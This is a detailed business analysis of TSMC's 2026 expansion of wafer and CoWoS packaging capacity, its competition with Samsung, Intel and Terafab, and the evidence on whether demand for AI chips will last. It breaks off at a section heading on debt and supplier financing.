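### New factories for an existing node

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node once the node has reached its planned size. Lin said in January that sales on a new node used to peak in its second or third year, and customers then moved on. A factory that opened later would have missed the years of highest sales. Lin noted that nodes now earn high revenue even in their fourth or fifth year. Wei said this is because customers adopt a node in successive waves.

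In April he announced three new factories for N3. The table compares the April schedule with the one TSMC gave in October.

| Factory | Start of volume production, as of April | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | – | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second factory | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | 2028 |

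The dates still hold, and TSMC has added a fourth factory. The change in Arizona is small because the third quarter falls within the second half. None of these factories is producing yet, so the first test of the schedule will come in Tainan in the first half of 2027.

The Tainan dates look too early for factories that take two to three years to build. The first is due to open about a year after Wei announced it, and the additional one less than two years after. TSMC has probably assigned N3 to buildings it had already begun or planned, as it did in Japan, where construction was under way in January before TSMC had decided which node the factory would use.

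These are also only the dates when production begins, and reaching full output takes another one to two years. The first Tainan factory will therefore be fully productive in 2028 or 2029, and the Japanese one in 2029 or 2030. This is why Wei told Hariharan that supply would stay very tight in 2027. The larger addition that year should come from N2, since TSMC expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double.

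An N3 factory that opens in 2027 needs customers for a long time. If TSMC depreciates the machines over about five years, their cost will still reduce its profit in 2032, ten years after N3 production started. The risk from weak demand is smaller if TSMC can later convert the machines to other uses, as it is now doing with N5.

### Arizona and the wider expansion

TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024. The company has started building a third and in January was applying for permits for a fourth and for its first packaging plant there. It also bought a second large piece of land. TSMC has said about 30% of its capacity for N2 and newer nodes will be in Arizona once the site is complete.

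In July Wei announced another US$100 billion for Arizona, bringing the planned total to US$265 billion. He said the new money would pay for probably four or more additional factories, including packaging plants. The total is more than four times the 2026 budget, so TSMC must intend to spread it over many years. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market. It is therefore hard to tell from the announcement how much capacity TSMC will have by any given year.

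TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October, according to the transcript that 张 published. It plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. The accompanying article gives a figure of nearly 25, but the transcript's figure is closer to the planned total. TSMC has also sent teams to Texas to look at sites, though it has not chosen one or named an amount.

### The risk of building too much

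Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about the budget, and that careless spending would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. The budget is hard to set because customers' forecasts can add up to more than the market will buy. If two chip designers each expect to win the same cloud company's order, both will ask TSMC for the wafers. Wei said in July that he believed every customer but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

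TSMC therefore discounts what its customers tell it and also looks at the data centres. Wei said it was checking the buildings and server racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. These checks can show that a customer has somewhere to put its chips in the next year or so, but they are much less useful for 2028 and 2029, when most of the new capacity will arrive.

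As a rough estimate, if TSMC spent US$62 billion on machines with a five-year life and needed none of them, depreciation would cost it about US$12 billion a year, or 7% of its 2026 revenue. That would lower its gross margin from 66% to about 59%, still above the long-term target of 56%. Three such years of spending in a row would raise the annual cost to 21% of revenue and take the margin well below the target. A glut would be worse, because the older factories would lose orders too.

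It would be unlikely to threaten TSMC's survival. In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC used only 54% of its operating cash flow for capital spending, and it held US$126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. TSMC can also slow its spending by putting up a building and delaying the purchase of the machines, which cost more. Wei has left himself room to do this in Arizona.

### The risk of building too little

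Lin asked in April whether TSMC would spend more to keep customers from turning to competitors. Wei replied that TSMC planned capacity around customer demand, not in response to competitors. In July he told Hariharan that TSMC "definitely" considered the competition whenever it thought about business. In October he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. He may have meant much the same each time, but he had become more willing to treat the shortage as a competitive problem.

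His main defence is that rivals can't catch up quickly either. He said in April that there are "no shortcuts", because rivals need as long as TSMC does to build a factory. Changing foundries is also slow, because customers need two to three years to design a product for a new process and another one to two to bring it to full production.

Customers are slow to switch chipmakers, which protects TSMC in the short run. But a customer that starts designing for Samsung or Intel in 2026 will need that company's wafers around 2029, just when TSMC's new factories are filling up. It would then be slow to switch back, for the same reasons.

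TSMC's record results in 2026 are poor evidence that rivals have failed to win customers. While its factories are full, an order that goes to Samsung costs TSMC no revenue, because another customer buys the wafers. Any loss would show in its sales only once the shortage ended.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung has won some AI business. Charles Shi of Needham pointed out in April that Samsung makes Nvidia's LPU, a new AI processor, and said this looked like Samsung's first real advance in AI chips. But Nvidia acquired the LPU business, and Shi said the chip was at Samsung "for historical reasons", so the arrangement doesn't show that TSMC's shortage drove Nvidia away. Wei said TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation.

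Tesla is a better example. It has signed deals with Samsung while remaining a TSMC customer, and Hariharan thought the main reason was TSMC's lack of capacity. Wei did not dispute this, but answered that TSMC was building new factories too.

Intel is both a customer and a competitor of TSMC. In January Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about possible partnerships between Intel's foundry and Nvidia or Apple. Wei called Intel "formidable" but said he was not afraid of losing market share to it. Analysts have also asked whether TSMC is falling behind by waiting until 2030 to use high-NA lithography machines, ASML's newest and most expensive type of EUV equipment. Wei said in October that the machines would be mature and cheap enough for mass production by 2030, and that waiting did not put TSMC at a disadvantage.

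Zhang (2026) reports in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* that Intel joined Terafab in April and is due to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging. The governor of Texas announced in August that Musk's company SpaceX would build the complex northwest of Houston. The first phase is to cost more than US$16.8 billion, only slightly more than TSMC spent in the second quarter. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on a general framework but not on specific projects, dates or spending commitments.

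Terafab can't relieve the shortage soon. If construction had begun in August 2026 and gone as fast as Wei says is possible, the first chips would come in the second half of 2028 or in 2029. Musk's plans may slow it down. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* that Musk wants to start with standard machines, modify them to work faster and build his own where there are bottlenecks. Even experienced chipmakers could find that difficult, and his companies have never run a factory for advanced chips.

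By October Musk was negotiating with TSMC itself. Wei confirmed that they were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said he was open to different forms of cooperation, but that "the fab has to be run by TSMC". Musk had said a week earlier that his own companies would build and operate the complex. But he also said that TSMC could sublease part of it, which would let TSMC run that part itself.

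According to 박, people in the chip industry suspect that Wei wants to keep TSMC's manufacturing know-how from a customer that could become a rival, though Wei did not say so. The talks also suggest that TSMC badly needs space, since it was considering using another company's factory even with nearly 20 of its own under construction.

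## Advanced packaging as a second limit on AI chip supply

AI processors must be packaged with their memory before customers can use them. In 2026 TSMC was short of both wafers and packaging capacity, and in July Wei said the packaging shortage was limiting his customers' growth. Outside estimates suggest that capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI processors, will nearly double in 2026 and could double again by 2028. But AI packages are getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. The shortage was severe enough that Wei welcomed a competing method from Intel.

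### How CoWoS joins processors and memory

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". The wafer in the name is not the one on which TSMC makes the processors. It is a second wafer that becomes the connecting layer, or interposer, a thin sheet of dense wiring. The work has five main steps:

1. TSMC tests the processors while they are still on their own wafer, cuts the wafer up and keeps the chips that work.
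2. It prepares the interposer wafer, which carries wiring but usually no transistors.
3. Machines place the processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on the interposer wafer and solder them to it through thousands of tiny metal bumps.
4. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, adds contacts to the underside of the interposer wafer and cuts it into separate modules.
5. TSMC or an outside firm mounts each module on a substrate (a small circuit board with coarser wiring), adds a lid that carries off heat, and tests the package.

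CoWoS-L, the version Nvidia uses for Blackwell, has an interposer made mostly of resin, with small pieces of silicon only where the wiring must be densest.

AI processors need an interposer because they exchange enormous amounts of data with their memory. A stack of HBM3E, the type of memory in Blackwell processors, has 1,024 data lines, so eight stacks need more than 8,000 wires. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many in the few millimetres between chips.

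Nvidia therefore couldn't buy the wafers and solder the processors to a board. The contacts on a bare chip are also much too small and close together for that, and a Blackwell processor consists of two chips that must be joined in packaging to work as one. Expensive finished wafers stay in inventory until a packaging line has room for them.

### The reticle limit and TSMC's roadmap

A lithography machine prints a chip through a mask, or reticle, and can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* defines this reticle limit as the largest chip that a manufacturer can print in a single step. The biggest AI chips are already close to this limit, so designers add computing power by putting several chips in one package.

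The interposer under those chips has to be larger than the reticle limit, so TSMC makes it from adjoining exposures or from several pieces. The industry gives its size as a multiple of that limit. A 5.5-reticle interposer has an area of about 47 square centimetres, equivalent to a square almost 7 centimetres wide, and sits on an even larger substrate.

TSMC (2026) presented its roadmap at a symposium in California on 22 April, six days after the first-quarter results. The sizes and dates in the table are TSMC's, and the areas are calculated from the reticle limit.

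| Technology | Size in reticles | Area (cm²) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 5.5 | 47 | Already running |
| CoWoS | 14 | 120 | 2028 |
| CoWoS | More than 14 | More than 120 | 2029 |
| SoW-X (system on wafer) | 40 | 343 | 2029 |

The 14-reticle version is meant to hold about ten large processor chips and 20 memory stacks. A year earlier, TSMC's target for 2027 was 9.5 reticles and up to 12 memory stacks, according to Converge Digest. In October, Wei said the 9- and 14-reticle versions were still in development, 张 reports. SoW-X would take up almost half the area of a 12-inch wafer.

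TSMC can also stack chips directly on top of each other with its SoIC method, which adds silicon without making the package wider. According to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026), TSMC is adding capacity for both SoIC and CoWoS, and the spacing between SoIC's vertical connections is due to shrink from 6 to 4.5 micrometres by 2029. That would fit about 1.8 times as many connections into the same area, which matches the improvement TSMC promises for stacked A14 chips over stacked N2 chips. Stacking makes cooling harder, though, because heat from the lower chip has to pass through the upper one.

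### Two bottlenecks in series

Every AI processor has to go through both wafer production and packaging, so whichever has less capacity limits the output. Suppose a foundry can make 10,000 processor wafers a month, each with enough good chips for 30 packages. It can also process 24,000 interposer wafers a month, each with room for 10 packages. It has enough chips for 300,000 packages a month but can finish only 240,000. The table shows what happens when this foundry expands.

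| | Packages the processor wafers can supply | Packages the packaging lines can finish | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 20% more processor wafers | 360,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 20% more packaging | 300,000 | 288,000 | 288,000 |
| 50% more packaging | 300,000 | 360,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% more wafers, 50% more packaging | 360,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |

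Extra processor wafers alone don't increase output, and they double the monthly surplus of unpackaged chips. Extra packaging capacity raises output at first, but a 50% expansion raises it by only 25% because processor wafers then become the limit.

Unlike this foundry, TSMC can use spare wafer capacity for phone chips, which don't need CoWoS. A packaging shortage therefore hurts TSMC's AI customers more than it hurts TSMC.

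On the April call, Hariharan said TSMC's customers were describing wafers as the biggest constraint. When Laura Chen of Citigroup asked about packaging, Wei said that capacity there was "very tight also" and that TSMC had to work with outside packaging firms, according to LSEG. By July he was saying that packaging was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth".

Packaging may have replaced wafers as the tighter limit in those three months, but Wei also called the wafer shortage very big in July. The limit can differ by customer, since some may be short of wafers and others of packaging slots.

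TSMC's spending also tends to keep the limits on wafers and packaging close together. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July how much of the capital budget went to packaging alone, Wei would not separate it from testing and masks, because TSMC shifts money to whichever stage is the bottleneck (LSEG's transcript). Sometimes that stage is testing, and he said testing machines were also in short supply because some new products need more testing.

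### Warping, heat and the move to panels

Larger packages are more likely to warp. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, and a typical substrate by roughly 15 millionths. When a package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the substrate shrinks more than the silicon above it, by about 0.17 millimetres across a 5.5-reticle interposer and 0.26 millimetres across a 14-reticle one. The package warps because solder holds the layers together. At the same curvature, the larger package would bow about 2.5 times as far, which can crack solder joints or leave them open.

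Heat makes this worse because the chips warm up and cool down whenever their workload changes, which repeatedly strains the joints. A warped package also makes poorer contact with its cooler, so it runs hotter.

In April, Wei agreed with Laura Chen that warping and heat were the main difficulties. He called mechanical stress "a very tough challenge" but was confident that TSMC had enough experience to solve these problems. In a Reuters report reposted online, Ian Cutress of the consultancy More Than Moore said that bending and cracking had been problems for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and that TSMC was not directly explaining how it would solve them.

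TSMC's yields suggest that it can make packages of the current size with few failures. Jun He, its vice president for advanced packaging, said in August that more than 98% of 5.5-reticle packages worked, and as many as 99% for some products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Factory yields don't show how well the packages work after years in a data centre, and yields at 5.5 reticles are a poor guide to yields at 14. If a package with 10 chips has a yield of 98% and each chip adds the same risk, one with 30 chips would have a yield of 94%, and each failure would waste three times as many chips.

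A third difficulty is that larger square interposers waste more of the edge of a round wafer. A 12-inch wafer fits ten interposers the size of 5.5 reticles, but only three the size of 14. The larger interposer has about 2.5 times the area of the smaller one, but each package needs 3.3 times as much of a wafer.

CoPoS, or "chip on panel on substrate", replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A panel 50 centimetres square has 3.5 times the area of a 12-inch wafer and would hold 16 of the 14-reticle interposers, more than five times as many as the wafer. But a larger panel is harder to keep flat, and TSMC needs new machines to handle it.

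In April Wei said TSMC was building a pilot line for CoPoS and expected production "a couple of years later". In July he said a new line needed about another year to mature. He was answering a question about glass substrates and did not name CoPoS, but he probably meant the same line. The two statements are compatible if the pilot line is ready in mid-2027 and volume production follows in 2028. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that TSMC was speeding up the project. In October Wei gave cost as the reason for the project.

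### Estimates of CoWoS capacity

At its symposium in Taiwan in May, TSMC said its combined CoWoS and SoIC packaging capacity would grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Design & Reuse. The figures in wafers a month come from analysts and the trade press rather than TSMC.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 35,000 | Deloitte |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 | Deloitte (projection) |
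| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Press estimate |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plans |

*TSMC at the Center of the AI Boom*, from longyield's investor newsletter, gives the Deloitte figures. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) cites the Taiwanese site TechNews for the 2026 and 2028 estimates. The 2027 figure comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

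These estimates agree well with TSMC's growth rate. Three years of 80% growth from 35,000 wafers a month would give about 204,000 in 2027. But this is weak confirmation, since the estimators may have started from the same growth rate.

Packaging fell behind in 2026, possibly because the supply of AI chips grew faster than the capacity to package them. The estimated increase in packaging capacity from 70,000 to 130,000 in a year is equivalent to about 36% in half a year, while TSMC's N3 sales rose by about 70% between the first and third quarters. The two rates aren't directly comparable because many N3 wafers go into phones.

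Growth in wafer capacity also overstates growth in the number of packages TSMC can make, because fewer large packages fit on each wafer. At 10 packages a wafer, 130,000 wafers a month is enough for 1.3 million 5.5-reticle packages. If TSMC used 260,000 wafers entirely for 14-reticle packages, at three a wafer, it would get only 780,000. Their total area would be about 53% larger, even though wafer capacity had doubled. TSMC will not switch all its production at once, but the trend to larger packages will absorb part of the expansion.

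Packaging can expand faster than wafer production. In July, Chen put delivery times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, compared with the two to three years it takes to build a wafer factory. TSMC had not yet chosen its suppliers, and even machines ordered that month would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest. Much further delay could keep TSMC from reaching 200,000 wafers a month in 2027.

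### New sites and outside packaging firms

TSMC has not said how many of the 13 factories it plans in Taiwan are for packaging. Its newer packaging sites include Chiayi and a former display factory in Tainan that it bought from Innolux in 2024. Reusing a building saves time, but it is harder to do for wafer production because the clean rooms have stricter requirements.

TrendForce reported in May that TSMC expected to start work on its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. The plant is due to open by 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026). Until then, AI processors made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan or to another company for packaging, so the wafer factory alone doesn't end American customers' dependence on Taiwan.

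Amkor, an American packaging company, could close this gap sooner. It is building a plant in Arizona, and in October 2024 it agreed with TSMC to package chips from TSMC's factory there. AsiaAI.FYI reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and cloud companies were turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, for more capacity.

ASE, the largest outside packaging firm, has mainly taken over the last stage of CoWoS, in which the finished module goes onto its substrate. That stage is the easiest to hand over because it most resembles ordinary packaging. Outsourcing it doesn't relieve a shortage in the earlier stage, where the chips go onto the interposer, unless the outside firm learns to do that as well.

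TSMC's outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) partners were expanding by July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). In October, *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (三立新聞網, 2026) reported that TSMC had found another company to help with CoWoS, apparently the American foundry GlobalFoundries.

More packaging lines won't increase the supply of AI chips if other parts run out. In August, Jun He named memory and ABF, an insulating film used in substrates, as bottlenecks for AI chips, and larger packages need more of both.

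### Intel's EMIB

Intel's method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), uses small silicon bridges set into the substrate where two chips meet, instead of a large interposer. The rest of each chip connects directly to the substrate. Package size therefore doesn't depend on how many interposers fit on a round wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which shorten the path for power.

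Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said in April that some AI customers were considering Intel's EMIB packaging for very large designs. He asked whether TSMC would let Intel package chips made by TSMC. Wei called competitors' technology "very attractive" and said customers would have more choices, but added that TSMC did not "leave any business on the table".

In July he openly welcomed EMIB-T and hoped it would succeed, explaining that more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell wafers, which are most of its business. Similarly, if Intel packaged the surplus chips of the imaginary foundry with two bottlenecks, the foundry could sell enough chips for 300,000 packages a month instead of 240,000, without building anything.

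Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether Intel could use packaging to win wafer business from TSMC. Wei answered that the two businesses are different, and that otherwise ASE would have become a wafer competitor. But Intel has advanced wafer factories and ASE does not, so the comparison is not very reassuring. A customer that already relies on Intel for packaging may find it easier to try Intel's wafers, although it would still need years to design a chip for them. Wei will probably be less welcoming once TSMC has spare packaging capacity, since every package Intel makes would then cost TSMC revenue.

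Nobody on the April or July call said how much work had moved to Intel. In October an analyst asked whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver. According to 张, Wei did not answer directly but said getting customers' products to market came first. He also said TSMC was the only company producing packages of about five reticles in volume.

### Capacity in late 2026

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS packaging and N3 and N2 wafers were still in short supply in September, and that Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%, though the company has not confirmed this.

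Competition for packaging is also spreading beyond accelerators. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, because AI agents are increasing demand for AMD's processors. Nvidia's smaller share need not mean fewer packages if total capacity grows. For example, if capacity grew from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, a customer whose share fell from 60% to 50% would still get 28% more capacity.

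In October, Wei said that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders (郑's report). AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to expect a packaging bottleneck until at least 2028. Packaging could catch up with demand before wafer production does, because its equipment arrives within a year and several other companies can share the work. This can happen only if packages don't grow faster than TSMC can add lines.

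## Whether the results show lasting demand for AI chips

TSMC's customers bought nearly all the advanced chips it could make in 2026, but this is much weaker evidence about demand after 2028, when most of its new capacity will come into use. Orders will then depend on how much cloud companies and AI developers earn from the chips. Revenue at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was about 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but the company has also committed to spending about US$895 billion. TSMC's history is another reason for caution. During the 2021 chip shortage, it planned to invest US$100 billion, but its revenue fell in 2023.

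### Orders, shipments, use and income

"Demand for AI chips" can mean that a chip designer orders wafers, that TSMC ships the chips and records revenue, that a data centre runs them, or that someone pays for the result. Any of these can happen without the next. For example, a chip can sit in a warehouse waiting for a data centre with enough electricity, or it can run a service that people use only because it is free.

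| Stage | Evidence in 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Wei's statements that demand exceeds supply | How many orders customers would cancel if chips were plentiful |
| Shipment | TSMC's revenue | Whether the chips are running |
| Use | The amount of data that AI models process | Whether users would pay the full cost |
| Income | Sales of cloud companies and AI developers | Whether the sales will cover the cost of the chips |

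TSMC could also keep reporting good results for several quarters after AI services began to earn less than their owners expected. Customers now begin working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the chips, according to the company's transcript of its January call.

The argument from TSMC's results to lasting demand has four steps:

1. TSMC sold nearly all the advanced capacity it had.
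2. The orders reflect a real need for chips.
3. The buyers can keep paying.
4. Demand will therefore last long enough to fill the factories now under construction.

The quarterly results directly support only the claim about capacity. The rest depends on what TSMC's customers and their customers do.

### Full factories

TSMC's most advanced lines were almost certainly full. Brett Simpson of Arete Research said in January that TSMC had been short of capacity for AI customers since 2024. It was still short in October, when it said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

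TSMC's older production lines were not all full. Overall utilisation rose in both the first and second quarters, so some machines must have been idle before. In July, Wei said demand for older processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power-management chips and image sensors, according to LSEG.

Full factories show that demand at least matches supply, but supply may be low. TSMC spent an average of about US$33 billion a year on factories and equipment in 2021 and 2022, but only about US$30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Because a factory takes two to three years to build, that caution limited what TSMC could make in 2026 and partly caused the shortage.

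However, low supply can't explain the growth in sales. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was about 68% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

### Wei's checks on the orders

Wei's main evidence that the orders are real comes from the cloud companies, which buy most AI processors from TSMC's customers. In October 2025 he said they were asking TSMC directly for capacity, according to heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* (2025).

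In January Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan told Wei that investors were worried about a bubble. Wei answered that he had spent three to four months talking to customers and all the cloud providers, who had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow. One said it had helped its social media service attract more users. Wei also looked at their finances and concluded that "they are very rich". AI had helped to raise productivity in TSMC's own factories too, and Wei said that even a 1% or 2% gain was valuable.

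This evidence is weaker because the cloud companies were competing for scarce chips and so had good reason to sound confident. When Wei asked one of them about electricity, it said that it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier, that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck, and that he should not worry about anything else. This may well have been true, but a company that wanted more chips would have said it even if it were not.

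TSMC has since relied less on what customers tell it. In January Wei said TSMC was also looking at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. In October he said that TSMC's own inspections of American data centres had gone well, according to 张. A site visit is better evidence than a customer's forecast because a cloud company is unlikely to build an expensive data centre just to convince a supplier of its demand. But a visit shows only that the company expects to use the chips, and the company could be wrong.

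### Over-ordering

Customers tend to order too much when chips are scarce. If they expect to receive only part of an order, they ask for more than they need, and they may also stockpile chips in case the shortage gets worse. Rival chip designers may order wafers for the same cloud contract, which is why Wei discounts their forecasts.

A reserve can make demand look unstable even when use is steady. Suppose a company uses 100 processors a quarter but buys 115, adding 60 to its reserve over a year. When the shortage ends, it uses up the extra 60 over two quarters and buys only 70 in each. Its orders have fallen by 39%, although it still uses 100 processors a quarter.

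AI processors are less suitable for hoarding than most chips because they are expensive and lose value quickly, with a better model coming out every year or two. Over-ordering was easier in 2021, when many of the chips in short supply were cheap ones that a carmaker could store for years. Ordering the same processor from two foundries is also difficult, since each would need its own version of the design.

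TSMC's accounts show no sign of a glut so far. It held 80 days of inventory at the end of March, 87 days at the end of June and 82 days at the end of September. TSMC attributed the second-quarter increase to the start of N2 production and the later decrease to higher shipments. Customers took 26 to 29 days to pay, so they weren't delaying payment much. But these figures cover only what TSMC holds and is owed, and surplus processors would pile up at its customers or in the cloud companies' warehouses.

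Nvidia's sales help fill this gap. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports revenue of US$115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, about 93% of it from data centres. That was 42% more than two quarters earlier. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, while TSMC's high-performance computing revenue rose by about two-thirds. If Nvidia had been accumulating many unsold chips, its purchases would probably have grown faster than its sales. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's prices may have risen and TSMC's figure includes many other customers. It also doesn't show whether Nvidia's customers have switched the processors on.

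### Growing use of AI agents

Wei attributes the rise in orders to the spread of AI agents, which may call on a model at every step of a task. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, so the number of tokens is a measure of how much the models are used. Wei said on a call in April that the change from chatbots to agents was causing "another step up" in token consumption. On the same call, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs said token use had grown faster in the first quarter than people had expected, according to LSEG.

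Token counts are better evidence of need than chip orders, which customers can place just to reserve a place in TSMC's queue. But demand for chips grows more slowly than token use if chips and models become more efficient. If token use rises tenfold while each processor handles five times as many tokens, data centres need only twice as many processors. If token use then doubles while the number of tokens each processor handles rises fivefold again, they need fewer processors than before.

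Wei expects efficiency to increase demand. In October he said that the spread of AI models anyone can download would make AI cheaper to use and lead to more orders for advanced chips. Lower prices have often increased demand for computing. But the size of the increase depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices, and that response could weaken once the most valuable uses have been taken up.

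Tokens also differ in value. A company may pay well for an agent that writes working software, but an agent that repeats a failed step 20 times also uses tokens. Income is therefore a better measure of demand than token use alone.

### A few large buyers

TSMC's AI revenue depends mostly on decisions by a small number of companies. Customer A, probably Nvidia, accounted for 12% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and 19% in 2025, according to the report that user nl reposted. Apple's share fell from 22% to 17%, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Surpasses Apple as TSMC's Largest Revenue Contributor*.

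The two largest customers' combined share of TSMC's revenue rose only from 34% to 36%, but TSMC's growth became more dependent on one of them. Customer A bought NT$375 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, about two-fifths of TSMC's increase in revenue, while Apple's purchases hardly grew.

In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that TSMC seemed to depend more on its five largest customers than ever, and asked about the risk. Wei said that he was not concerned, that he was happy to see customers grow, and that there were "a lot of new players" in AI.

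New customers reduce the risk only if they sell to different buyers. Nvidia, AMD and the companies that help design custom AI chips all sell to many of the same cloud companies. If the cloud companies cut their budgets, TSMC could lose orders from all these chip designers at once. During a shortage, TSMC can give one customer's unused wafers to another, but that doesn't help when every customer wants fewer wafers.

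The cloud companies depend on a few customers too. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had US$625 billion of commercial contracts for services it had not yet delivered, and about 45% of that came from the AI developer OpenAI. When a cloud company tells Wei that it has contracts for its new data centres, those contracts may depend on an AI developer's future growth.

### What the cloud companies spend and earn

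When TSMC reported its results in April, the largest cloud companies were planning heavy investment in 2026: about US$200 billion by Amazon, US$175 billion to US$185 billion by Alphabet, and US$115 billion to US$135 billion by Meta. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its plans are harder to compare, but it had spent US$37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If Microsoft kept spending at that rate, the four companies would together spend about US$640 billion to US$670 billion in a year. This is nearly four times TSMC's expected revenue for 2026, though it covers buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses as well as chips.

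Their cloud sales were also growing fast. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue rose 24% to US$35.6 billion at Amazon's cloud business and 48% to US$17.7 billion at Alphabet's. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 39%.

Spending still far exceeded these sales. Amazon and Alphabet together planned to invest about US$380 billion in 2026, while their cloud businesses were bringing in about US$213 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because both companies also use AI chips in their own products. But cloud revenue also has to pay for staff, electricity and older equipment, so it would have to keep growing quickly for several years to justify this spending.

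Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, doubts that demand for AI chips will last. In November 2025 he argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that AI processors last longer than they do. A company that buys US$60 billion of processors records depreciation of US$10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, but US$20 billion a year if it expects three. Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by US$176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

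Nvidia replied that its customers' assumption of four to six years reflects how long the processors stay in use, and that models it introduced in 2020 were still busy. This is a reasonable answer while computing power is scarce. When it is plentiful, an old processor that uses much more electricity for the same work may no longer be worth running.

Burry made a broader argument in a published discussion with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in January 2026. He recalled that when a competitor installed an escalator across the street from a department store Warren Buffett owned, Buffett's store had to install one too, and neither store gained anything from it. Burry expects most companies' use of AI to turn out the same way.

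If he is right, AI could be useful to consumers and still earn little for the companies that pay for it. But both stores still bought an escalator, and competition can likewise keep chip orders high for years without good returns, as long as the buyers have other profits to spend. This makes a sudden collapse in the largest cloud companies' orders less likely, but it also means their orders are not proof of good returns.

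### Anthropic's growth and commitments

Anthropic sells access to its models, so its revenue measures what customers pay for AI itself. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), its revenue was US$17 billion in the third quarter, up from US$1.4 billion a year earlier. This is the strongest evidence that using AI chips can bring in a lot of money. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups spending investors' money, but they would have little reason to buy so much more if the models were not useful to them.

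Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast. No company could sustain 144% growth for long.

Anthropic also had an operating loss of US$567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. This supports the view that the need is real, because a company with idle processors would not pay high prices for more. It is less encouraging about whether the buyers can keep paying, since the extra computing cost Anthropic its profit. (The net loss of US$23.3 billion is a poor guide to the business because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares.)

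Anthropic's future spending commitments came to about US$895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need 13 years to bring in that much revenue, or a little under five years if revenue grew 10% every quarter. Either way, nothing would be left for salaries or other costs. Whether Anthropic can meet the commitments therefore depends on its growth, when the payments fall due and how much it can raise from investors.

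Chip suppliers can rely on the demand from the commitments only if the customers can pay. If Anthropic grew much more slowly than it expects, its suppliers would probably have to accept later or smaller payments, and they would then need fewer chips.

### Debt and financing by suppliers

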